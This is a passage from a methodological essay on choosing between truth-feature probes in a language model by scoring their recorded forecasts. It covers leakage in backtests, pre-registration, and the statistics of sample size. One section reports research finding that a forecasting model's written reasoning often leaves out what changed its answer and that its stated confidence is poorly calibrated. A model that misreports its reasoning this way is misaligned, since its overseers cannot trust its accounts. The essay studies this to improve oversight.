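The record should include everything someone outside the team would need to recompute each probability: the model's weights, the exact prompts, the layer, the probe's weights, the averages to subtract, the direction and the value of a. It should also include the questions, the criteria for resolving them and the scoring rule. The team needs its own copy of the model, because a company that serves a model over the internet may update it and usually doesn't give users access to its activations. The probabilities themselves should be recorded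 too, since different hardware can round the calculations differently.

Leaving even one choice open, such as which layer to use, can produce a spurious success. Vicidomini shuffled the true and false labels of 45 pairs of well-known facts 200 times and picked the model's best-scoring layer each time. Although the labels were meaningless, the best layer scored 0.588 on average and above 0.664 in about one shuffle in twenty.

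Publishing the probabilities would establish when they were recorded but might influence the events. The team can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that contains the probabilities. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that nothing has changed, since changing a single digit would produce a different hash. The date should come from a public archive or another third party whose clock the team doesn't control.

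A hash can't be used to check a prediction if the original file is lost. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent upcoming choices, reports hashes, the model version and its selection rules, and notes that hashes can't replace access to the files. An outside archive should therefore hold a sealed copy. A dishonest team could also register 1,000 sets of predictions and reveal only the best. To guard against this, the team should put all candidates and questions in one file and deposit it in a register that shows everything the team has deposited.

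Once the predictions are recorded, the team may no longer drop questions that look unfair, try another prompt or refit a probe. If it finds a mistake, such as reading the wrong layer, it should still score the original predictions and report the corrected ones separately.

### Statements about the future

Researchers usually use settled facts to find and check truth features, and the trivial facts that fix a feature's direction are settled too. But a candidate may give a low score to an unsettled claim, such as "The river will rise above 6 meters by May 31," because the event hasn't happened yet, even if the model represents it as likely.

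Both statements in the pair may get low scores because neither is settled. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found a third signal in the activations, distinct from true and false. Probes with only two categories classified the invented statements as true or false, sometimes with high confidence. Nobody seems to have checked whether statements about future events produce the same third signal.

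The sum of the two scores can reveal this problem. If the river statement gets 0.15 and its negation 0.12, the average q is 0.515, which looks like genuine uncertainty, but the scores add up to only 0.27. The check works only if the averages subtracted from the activations are computed from statements about settled facts. If they are computed from the statements about the future, the subtraction removes any drop that those statements share.

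A candidate may also track whether a statement is true now instead of whether it will come true. If the river hasn't risen yet, the statement that it will rise gets a low score and its negation a high one, and the two add up to 1. This candidate could do well in the test by accident if few of the events happen. For example, if only 10% happen, a constant forecast of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, which may be lower, and so better, than that of a candidate that separates likely events from unlikely ones imperfectly.

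Future events that are already certain would show whether a candidate is reading "not yet true". A total solar eclipse will cross Egypt on August 2, 2027, so a candidate that gives this statement a low score is probably doing so. Random draws provide intermediate cases. If someone will draw one of 100 balls numbered 1 to 100 tomorrow, the statements that the number will be at most 90, 50 and 10 should get clearly decreasing scores, close to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 after calibration. A candidate that treats them all as unsettled will give them similar scores. The team doesn't have to wait for the draw, because it already knows the odds.

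Researchers can also add a dummy candidate that always predicts no change. If a real candidate's answers closely match the dummy's, its good score is weak evidence that it tracks truth.

Statements about coming events may also differ from old facts because they often contain names that the model learned late in training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned in six stages. Linear probes on its activations distinguished names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy. A candidate that responds to when the model learned a name could score statements about new subjects differently, regardless of truth. To check for this, the team can compare the candidate's accuracy on old and recent settled facts.

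Research on context gives some reason to expect that truth features can respond to evidence about unsettled matters. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models statements about a picture the models couldn't see. Nobody can tell whether "The children are wet" is true from the statement alone, but it very probably is true given the premise that four children are playing in water. One probe, fitted to examples with premises, gave an average score of 0.90 to statements that the premise supported and 0.10 to statements that it contradicted.

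The average score without a premise was about 0.5, but that is weak evidence that the probe represents uncertainty, because Schouten and colleagues centered the activations first. In another experiment, they shifted the activations for the premise toward "false". The probability of statements that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the direction seems to affect the model's inferences.

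Irrelevant text also affected the probes. For many of those fitted without premises, a string of random characters moved the probability about as much as the real premise did. In one comparison on science questions, this error was 1.04 times the size of the real premise's effect for a probe fitted without premises, and 0.52 times for one fitted with them. The models were small (7 or 13 billion parameters) and are now old, but the test is easy to repeat. The team can score the river statement three times, preceded by "The mountain snow is twice as deep as usual", by an unrelated sentence, and by random characters. Only the sentence about snow should change the score much.

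If a candidate fails these tests, it may help to reword the statement as a claim about the present, such as "The chance that the river rises above 6 meters by May 31 is more than 30%." Repeating the statement with other percentages gives an estimate of the probability. But people publish such estimates, so this wording may draw every candidate toward human opinion.

### Forecasts in a model's activations

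Activations contain information about whether forecasts will come true. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer trained for forecasting. They used OpenForesight, a public set of more than 52,000 short-answer training questions, such as which court will hold a hearing. Most prompts included news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and its confidence in that answer.

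Sarfati and colleagues trained the probes to predict another language model's verdict on whether each answer matched the real outcome. They tried all 36 layers and three ways of combining activations across the text. They tested the probes on 302 other questions, which the probed model answered ten times each. The probe they chose and the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, both scoring about 0.76.

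However, the probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The average gap was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on questions from Al Jazeera news (0.140 against 0.178), though it did worse on the Al Jazeera questions than on the original test.

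They repeated the experiment with GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they had not trained for forecasting. The calibration gap fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for Air. The probes also seemed better at separating right from wrong answers, but the written reasoning sometimes revealed the answer or the confidence before the point where the probe stopped reading. With those cases excluded, the probes' advantage was still clear for Air but could have been due to chance for Flash.

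Much of the forecast was fixed before the reasoning began. Probes that read Eternis-Forecaster 8B at the end of the prompt already scored about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues also had the 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

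A team that reads candidates immediately after the question may therefore lose little accuracy on news questions. It could lose more on other subjects, since Bansal and colleagues found that reasoning considerably improved predictions of machine-learning experiments.

The articles in the prompt had a much larger effect. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer and 26% to 33% when they did not. Part of the probe's success may come from recognizing prompts that contain an obvious answer. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the claim and openly cited it on 81% of questions. One such article could therefore skew all of a team's candidates in the same direction.

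The model's written reasoning did not reliably reflect such influences. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly changed the forecast, the reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. Across both experiments, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time.

However, these probes were trained on resolved answers, so their success doesn't show that outcomes can identify the right feature among several that researchers found without labels. They also estimate whether the model's own answer is right, whereas a candidate truth feature has to score any statement the team gives it. Finally, there was no human-belief candidate to compare them with.

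### Whether anyone has tried the whole procedure

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a run of the whole procedure, though researchers have carried out parts of it. Burns and colleagues found features without labels but scored them on questions with known answers. Vicidomini wrote down predictions before running experiments and reported two that failed, but the predictions were about the structure of truth directions. Sarfati and colleagues scored probes on real forecasts after training the probes on other outcomes.

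No paper seems to describe recording several label-free candidates' predictions on open questions and then using the outcomes to choose between them. A company may have done this privately, or someone may have described a small trial informally. Until results from a full trial are public, we can't say how often real candidates' predictions differ, or how many candidates work on statements about the future at all.

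## Keeping resolved facts out of the model and the questions

A dated record of each candidate's answers is of little use if the model's training data or prompt already contained the outcomes. Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches the model, the candidate or the question before the team records a prediction. It is the main weakness of backtests, in which the team asks a model about past events as if they had not yet resolved. Some kinds of leakage also affect questions that are still open.

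### How leakage distorts the choice

Suppose a laboratory reports in March that an alloy survived its furnace test, journals and newspapers repeat the result, and a model trains on text up to June. In July, a team tests its candidate features on the question of whether the alloy survives. The own-belief candidate gives a probability of 0.98. The human-belief candidate gives 0.97, because informed people have also heard the result. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the question no longer separates the two. A backtest on well-known events may consist mostly of such questions.

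The damage is greater if one candidate represents belief at an earlier date, perhaps because its prompt asks for opinion as of January. If that candidate gives 0.30 and another gives 0.97, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.0009. The second would score better even if it tracked only what specialists think in July. The team would then mistake a comparison of old and new human opinion for evidence that it had found the model's own belief.

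Leaked outcomes are also concentrated among the questions on which the candidates disagree. Suppose two candidates disagree on 50 of 1,000 questions and each is right on 25 of those. On 20 other questions, both would have been wrong, but leakage changes the first candidate's answer to the right one. The candidates now disagree on 70 questions, and the first leads by 45 to 25, although leakage affected only 2% of the full set.

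Sometimes the model's training data includes a result that few specialists know. The own-belief candidate will then probably be right and the human-belief candidate wrong, so the leak favors the correct candidate. But the leak also favors a feature that tracks only what some text has reported, and that feature would be useless on questions that no text answers.

### Answers implied by the choice of questions

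*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of leakage in which the fact that a question can already be graded reveals its answer, even without any leaked text. If a time traveler from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and intends to grade the answer immediately, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. Similarly, if a test in 2025 reuses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and that question has already resolved, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

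Existing datasets contain many such questions. Danny Halawi and colleagues selected questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of these questions had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting. In a second dataset, by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

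In a live test, the team records the candidates' answers before anyone knows which questions will resolve early, so the answers can't depend on this clue. The early scores can still mislead the team. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen by December 31, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By July 1, about 15 questions have resolved, all as yes. On those 15, a candidate that always gives 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, and one that always gives 0.3 has a score of 0.49. At the end of the year, their scores on all 100 questions are 0.57 and 0.21. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of scoring. A team with a pool of open questions should therefore score each one at its deadline, even if the answer arrives sooner.

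Questions written from news articles after the event tend to resolve as yes, because the articles mostly report things that happened. They can also be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One question in a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of that dataset was like this, though they call the estimate subjective. Writing questions from later articles also leaves out some reasonable ones. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so nobody writes a question about its revenue that autumn.

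To measure how well the answers can be predicted from the wording alone, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions without any articles. Its pretraining data predates the events. It reached up to 80% accuracy on Dai and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting platforms, with equal numbers of each answer, it reached only 55% and 59%.

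A candidate feature that responds to newspaper-like detail would do well on such questions without tracking truth. Pairing each statement with its negation doesn't help, because both contain the detail. Some researchers add slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that the results were still too specific. Questions written and dated before the event are safer.

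### Later knowledge in search results

If the team adds news articles to the prompt, it must check that their dates are accurate. Many backtests rely on search engines' date filters. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They searched for pages from before each question opened, collected about 100 per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, and had a language model grade the pages for later information.

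At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A team that uses five articles per question would encounter fewer leaks than these figures suggest. The grader also made mistakes. It agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

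The leaks came about in four ways:

- Someone had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article had a new sidebar. Beside a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page omitted something it would otherwise have included. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.
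- The date on the page was wrong. A page that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. The researchers had chosen questions with at least one page that gave the answer, so the average benefit of such pages over all questions would be smaller.

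Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages are dated correctly. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The search engine probably used later knowledge to rank the old pages.

Copies of pages saved before the outcome avoid the problems of updates and sidebars. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used an offline collection of such news pages both to write questions and to find articles. The team should search its own collection with a simple method, such as counting matching words, because a modern search model could reintroduce associations from after the outcome.

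### Training cutoffs

A training cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data, but published cutoffs are less exact. Developers publish them to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues note that the date may cover only the main training text, not human feedback from later months. When they asked a version of GPT-4o about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, it gave no date, consistent with its October 2023 cutoff. When they stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting.

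Different ways of finding a model's cutoff can give very different dates. For gpt-oss-120b, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a declared cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023, and a cutoff of September 2021 from the model's own answer to a direct question. The measured cutoff is the date at which accuracy on questions about dated events drops. It is unsafe to assume that the model has seen no outcomes from after that date, because a few later training documents may contain one even if the model knows little about that period in general.

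Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage with standard prompting. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark built from biomedical papers, cites evidence that models still use later knowledge when it is causally relevant. It therefore includes only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest cutoff among its eight models. It dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 papers with earlier preprints.

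Researchers outside the large AI companies can read activations only from models with open weights. The four open-weight models in that benchmark have cutoffs between September 2025 and January 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, has a cutoff of June 2026. The earlier cutoffs help these researchers because they leave at least five more months of outcomes that should be absent from the open models' training text.

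### Copied crowd forecasts

Even with live questions, other people's forecasts can leak into the model. Paleka and colleagues mention a prediction market on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model that has read that page can repeat the market price.

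Including a crowd forecast in the prompt undermines the check that the model's forecasts are more accurate than people's, since a model that copies the crowd will seem to match its accuracy. It also brings the candidates' values closer together. If the prompt includes a market price of 0.40, both own belief and human belief may move toward 0.40, even if they would have been 0.70 and 0.35 without it.

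Market prices seem to be rare in article summaries but do occur. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) checked 1,024 summaries that its models had received. One contained the exact market price at the time of the forecast and seven contained figures close to it, together 0.8% of the summaries. The team can search its prompts for such figures and remove them. Prices that the model read in training are harder to remove, so questions first posted after the model's release are safer.

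### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Researchers usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff, and they treat better scores before the cutoff as a sign of memorization. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried this check on questions whose answers the models could not have memorized. For each of five leading models, they used only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff, then split those questions into an earlier and a later half.

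The score was the crowd's squared error minus the model's, so higher was better. Four of the five models scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the earlier half, and the usual check would have flagged all four.

Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model's training text includes a lot about the months just before its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast the next few weeks but is less useful a year later. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period of usable questions. When they restricted all five models to questions from that period, March to July 2026, the largest gap was 0.017 and none was clearly different from zero. This also makes it less likely that the published cutoffs were badly wrong, because a model with much later training text should still have shown a gap.

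Zhang and Stadie then proved that scores alone cannot reveal the amount of leakage. For questions that resolved before the cutoff:

observed error = leak-free error − leakage

The backtest measures only the observed error. If this averages 0.15, the model's error without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15, if there was no leakage, to 1. For example, it would be 0.25 if leakage lowered the error by 0.10. Adding questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that the backtest is free of leakage either, because the older questions may have been harder by about as much as leakage helped.

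### What a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't have to memorize an answer to benefit from leakage. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way toward the outcome:

P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY

P₀ is the forecast the model would have given without the leak, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is the fraction of the distance that the leak covers. The remaining error is (1 − w)(P₀ − Y). If b₀ is the squared error without the leak, the squared error with it is (1 − w)²b₀, and the improvement is:

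b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so a half-strength leak gives 75% of the benefit of full memorization. If the leak-free forecast was 0.30 and the event happened, the squared error without the leak would be 0.49. A half-strength leak moves the forecast to 0.65 and reduces the error to about 0.12. If the leak-free forecast was 0.90 instead, the error would already be only 0.01, so a leak could barely reduce it.

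Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, which are also the questions where own belief might have been more accurate than human belief. In the example, w = 0.3 raises the forecast from 0.30 to 0.51. Because this is above 0.5, the leak would create a disagreement with any candidate still at 0.30.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in a model. They further trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies got the same text, except that the outcomes stated in one copy's documents were removed from the other's. For each question, the number of times its document appeared was chosen at random from 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64.

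With no documents, the two copies scored about the same. The Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. At 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula, with one value of w for all questions, predicted most of these differences well but overestimated the benefit on the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of the leak. The experiment used one model and a low-compute form of additional training. Because it planted only correct outcomes, it couldn't test the assumption that leaks always pull forecasts toward the truth.

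The leaks also affected answers to other questions. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model that read them leaned toward "no" on questions in general, including those about later events.

### Two ways to estimate leakage

The missing information has to come from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to supply it. One is regression discontinuity, which uses a known cutoff. It assumes that a model's leak-free performance changes gradually over time, whereas memorization stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in average error at the cutoff therefore measures the leakage just before it. Extending the estimate to older questions requires a further assumption about how leak-free performance varies over time, and that assumption failed on the programming data Zhang and Stadie examined.

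In the planted-leak experiment, the copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. The true benefit per question was 0.024. Part of the excess came from the lean toward "no", which did more harm after the artificial cutoff than before it. In ordinary models, the jump can also be too small, because text about the last events before a cutoff may not have reached the training data and earlier reports may already have made some later outcomes obvious.

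Difference-in-differences uses a second model that was not trained on any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions resolved before its training cutoff and 0.21 on questions resolved after it, while the second model's score on similar questions rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If both scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage, 0.02 of the tested model's 0.06 rise is due to recency and other ordinary causes, and the other 0.04 is due to leakage. Adding 0.04 to 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.19 for the older questions.

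Recent knowledge must help the two models equally, even if one model is better than the other. A weak model may gain little from recent knowledge, and the method will then count some of the stronger model's gain as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5, a well-matched control, none of their five estimates was significantly above zero. When they replaced it with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, their main estimate rose to 0.055.

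They did find a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those related models had made in real time. Another comparison for the same model gave 0.034, which could have been chance. They therefore describe the result as a sign of leakage at the cutoff and make no broader claim about the model. Most of their tests could miss leakage below about 0.05 to 0.1, so their negative results don't rule out leakage that small.

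A team could apply regression discontinuity to one candidate's lead over another. If the lead is large before the cutoff and suddenly shrinks after it, leakage probably caused part of the lead. No one seems to have tried this, and it would need a lot of questions. The GPT-5.5 estimate used 60 questions from the 90 days before the cutoff. If two candidates disagreed on 5% of them, the team would have only three questions for comparing the candidates. Discarding every question that resolved before the cutoff is usually a simpler way to choose a candidate.

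### Training on resolved forecasts

Developers now train models to forecast by rewarding forecasts that match resolved outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. If a team trains its model this way, or fits a probe to the outcomes, and then scores a candidate feature on the same outcomes, the feature's agreement with them is accommodation, because the weights or the probe were selected to fit them.

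A model can learn about an outcome during training even if its prompts leave the outcome out. *Future-as-Label* (2026) gives the predicting model only information from before the event and uses a second model to determine the outcome afterward. This keeps the outcome out of the prompt, but each training step adjusts the predicting model's weights according to the outcome, so the weights can store information about it.

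Removing the exact training questions from the test isn't enough, because one outcome can reveal another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a training question about who will win an election, followed by one about who will win the primaries. A model that has learned who won the election can infer who won the winning party's primary. Likewise, if training included a flood at one town, a test question about flooding in the next town downstream on the same day is no longer open. Randomly dividing questions into training and test sets will split many such pairs between the two sets.

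Repeated forecasts on one question are an extreme case. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a single outcome to score forecasts that a model makes on several dates. This is legitimate in training if each forecast uses only information available on its date. But if a team put a March forecast in the training set and a May forecast of the same event in the test set, the training set would contain the answer to the test question.

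Putting the training questions in date order helps only partly. By the time the model reaches the hundredth event, its weights contain information about the previous 99, so it learns to predict what comes next and gets no practice at longer horizons. A stricter rule for the final test is to have the model make every forecast after the last training question has resolved, as the Polymarket study did. The study still lists wrong article dates as a possible leak.

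A team that calibrates its probes on resolved questions should follow the same rule, though the risk is much smaller because one number per candidate can't store the answers to hundreds of questions.

### Live questions, a buffer or a dated model

Live questions give the best protection against leaked outcomes, because no text about the outcome exists when the candidates answer. However, the team must wait for the questions to resolve, and copied crowd forecasts or scoring only the questions that resolve early can still distort the results.

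The second option is to use events from after the model's release. The weights can't contain anything that happened after the developer released them, so Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a strict upper limit on a model's knowledge. This holds only if the developer doesn't change the weights or add recent facts to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's question. Anthropic reportedly used the system prompt in its chat service to tell a model with a November 2024 cutoff who had become president in January 2025. A team that runs its own copy of an open model can rule out both problems. It should also leave a few months between the release and the first question, so that the news at release doesn't already point to the answer.

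Testing on events that happened after the training data ends gives immediate results for a model that has been out for a year, but few such events have happened yet for the newest models. The team may also know the outcomes already and choose a layer or prompt that fits them. To prevent this, a second group that never sees the probes can collect the questions and answers, and the team can fix and deposit its candidates before receiving that set.

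The third option is to use models trained only on old text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which kept out later edits. Ordinary examples for teaching a model to follow instructions might contain recent knowledge, so theirs used only words from a document of the right year, plus connecting words such as "and".

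Yan and colleagues then had the models rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's stock. When each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the difference was 0.330 percentage points. Much of the predictive ability in this task therefore didn't depend on training data about later events, which raised it by about a sixth.

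Researchers can test such models on years of outcomes without waiting for them. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) includes a model trained on no text from after 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events to test it on. *NoLBERT* (2025) excludes text from after 1995 and also text from before 1976, because old text can blur the meanings of words. For example, "running a program" once meant organizing an event.

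The disadvantage is that these models are weak. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, and the 2024 version scored 23.7% on a broad test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Such a model is very unlikely to contain more knowledge than informed people have, so outcomes would probably favor the human-belief candidate. A team could still use one to rehearse the procedure and find out whether it works, by searching the 2013 model for candidates, recording their answers to questions about 2014 and scoring them the same day. The best model for the real test is the strongest one whose weights the team can keep. The team can test it on questions that are still unresolved, or on questions about events after the model's release if there isn't time to wait for outcomes.

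### Signs of each failure

Most of these failures leave signs that a team can check for before it accepts a winner.

| Failure | How it would reveal itself |
|---|---|
| The model has read the outcomes | A candidate beats chance on past events that nobody could predict, such as lottery draws, or its lead shrinks suddenly at the cutoff |
| The published cutoff is too early | The model gives details of later events when the prompt states a later cutoff |
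| Early resolution gives away the answer | Almost every question that resolves early is a "yes", and the ranking changes once all the deadlines have passed |
| Someone wrote the questions from later news | A small, old language model beats chance using only the wording |
| The articles contain later information | A search of the articles finds events from after the question opened, or articles help far more in backtests than on live questions |
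| The candidates copy crowd forecasts | Their probabilities follow the market price, and they move when the team changes the price in the prompt |
| Training included related outcomes | The lead shrinks when the team drops test questions that share an event with a training question |
| The team knew the outcomes when it chose the candidates | The deposit of the probes is dated after the first reports of the outcomes, and the lead disappears on live questions |

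## How many resolved questions are needed

A candidate can win a leak-free test by luck. In the running example, own belief and human belief give opposite answers on 50 of 1,000 questions. Suppose own belief is right on 35 of those 50. Two equally good candidates would occasionally produce a split that uneven, and the team needs to know how often in order to judge the result. It also needs to know how many questions would make a lucky win unlikely, so that it can plan the test.

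### Only disagreements separate the candidates

Suppose each candidate answers only yes or no, and both are right on 760 of the 950 questions where they agree. Own belief is then right on 795 questions (79.5%) and human belief on 775 (77.5%). Each percentage has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the team drew a different set of similar questions. For an accuracy a on n questions, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), or about 1.3 percentage points here. If the candidates had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.8 points, and a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

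But the team scored both candidates on the same questions, so it can subtract one candidate's score from the other's on each question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The difference is +1 on 35 questions, −1 on 15 and 0 on 950. The average difference is still 2 points, but that is now almost three times its standard error, which is only 0.7 points.

Because questions on which the candidates agree always contribute zero, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, leaves them out. If only own belief is right on b questions and only human belief is right on c questions, the test computes:

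χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models. With b = 35 and c = 15, the formula gives 19² / 50 = 7.22. If two candidates were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

An exact calculation is safer when there are few disagreements. Exactly one candidate is right on each disagreement, so if the two are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. In 50 tosses, the probability that either heads or tails comes up at least 35 times is about 0.7%. This is the p-value of the 35–15 split, and it makes luck a poor explanation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this exact version, which is the same as the sign test, to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama.

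### How many disagreements are enough

Before the test, the team decides what risk of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the candidates are equally good (the two-sided 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

Let n be the number of disagreements and p the long-run share of them on which the better candidate is right. If the candidates are equally good, the observed share varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The team declares a winner when the share is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from 0.5, which happens by luck about 5% of the time. If one candidate really is better, its observed share varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and 80% of the time it is above p minus 0.84 of these. The test has 80% power when that point coincides with the threshold for declaring a winner:

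0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.7, this is (1.365 / 0.2)² = 46.6, so the team needs about 47 disagreements. If the candidates disagree on 5% of questions, the team needs about 930 questions. For p = 0.6, it needs 194 disagreements and about 3,900 questions, mainly because halving the distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of disagreements needed.

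| Disagreements the better candidate gets right | Disagreements needed | Total questions if they disagree on 5% | Total questions if they disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 15,700 | 3,900 |
| 60% | 194 | 3,900 | 970 |
| 70% | 47 | 930 | 230 |
| 80% | 20 | 390 | 96 |

The 50 disagreements in the running example are therefore barely enough if the better candidate is right on 70% of them. An exact calculation gives slightly lower power than the formula. A candidate must be right on at least 33 of the 50 to win, and one that is right 70% of the time has a 78% chance of doing so. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance drops to 24%, so the team would probably wait a year and learn nothing definite.

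The team can count the disagreements as soon as it records the predictions, so it knows then whether the test has a reasonable chance of success. If there are too few, it can add questions before waiting for any outcomes, preferably questions chosen to make the candidates disagree. Extra questions can be expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent about $830 per question on questions about finished experiments, and at that rate 930 questions would cost about $770,000.

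By the same calculation, an early result from a pool of open questions can settle little. In the earlier example, about 160 of 1,200 questions resolve within seven weeks. If the candidates disagree on 5% of these, the team has about eight disagreements, and only a score of 8–0 would be significant at the 5% level. A candidate that is right in 70% of disagreements has about a 6% chance of achieving that score. Over the full year, the pool provides about 60 disagreements, which is enough.

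### Comparing probabilities

The sign test treats probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 as the same answer, since both are above 0.5. The Brier score can use questions where two candidate features differ only in this way, but it needs many of them when the probabilities are close.

Suppose the true chance of each event is 0.7, own belief gives 0.7 and human belief gives 0.6. If the event happens, human belief's squared error is larger by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. If it doesn't happen, human belief's error is smaller by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. On average, own belief is ahead by:

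0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The result of a single question varies far more than that. The two possible differences, +0.07 and −0.13, are 0.20 apart, so the variance is 0.20² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0084 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The usual formula for the number of independent questions, with the same 5% level and 80% power, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (average difference)² = 7.84 × 0.0084 / 0.01² ≈ 660

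A difference of 0.2 between the two probabilities would take about 165 questions, and a difference of 0.05 about 2,600.

All this assumes own belief gives exactly the right probability. If the true chance is 0.68, own belief's average lead shrinks to 0.006 and the team needs about 1,900 questions. If it is 0.65, halfway between the two candidates' probabilities, the candidates are equally good and no number of questions will show that one is better.

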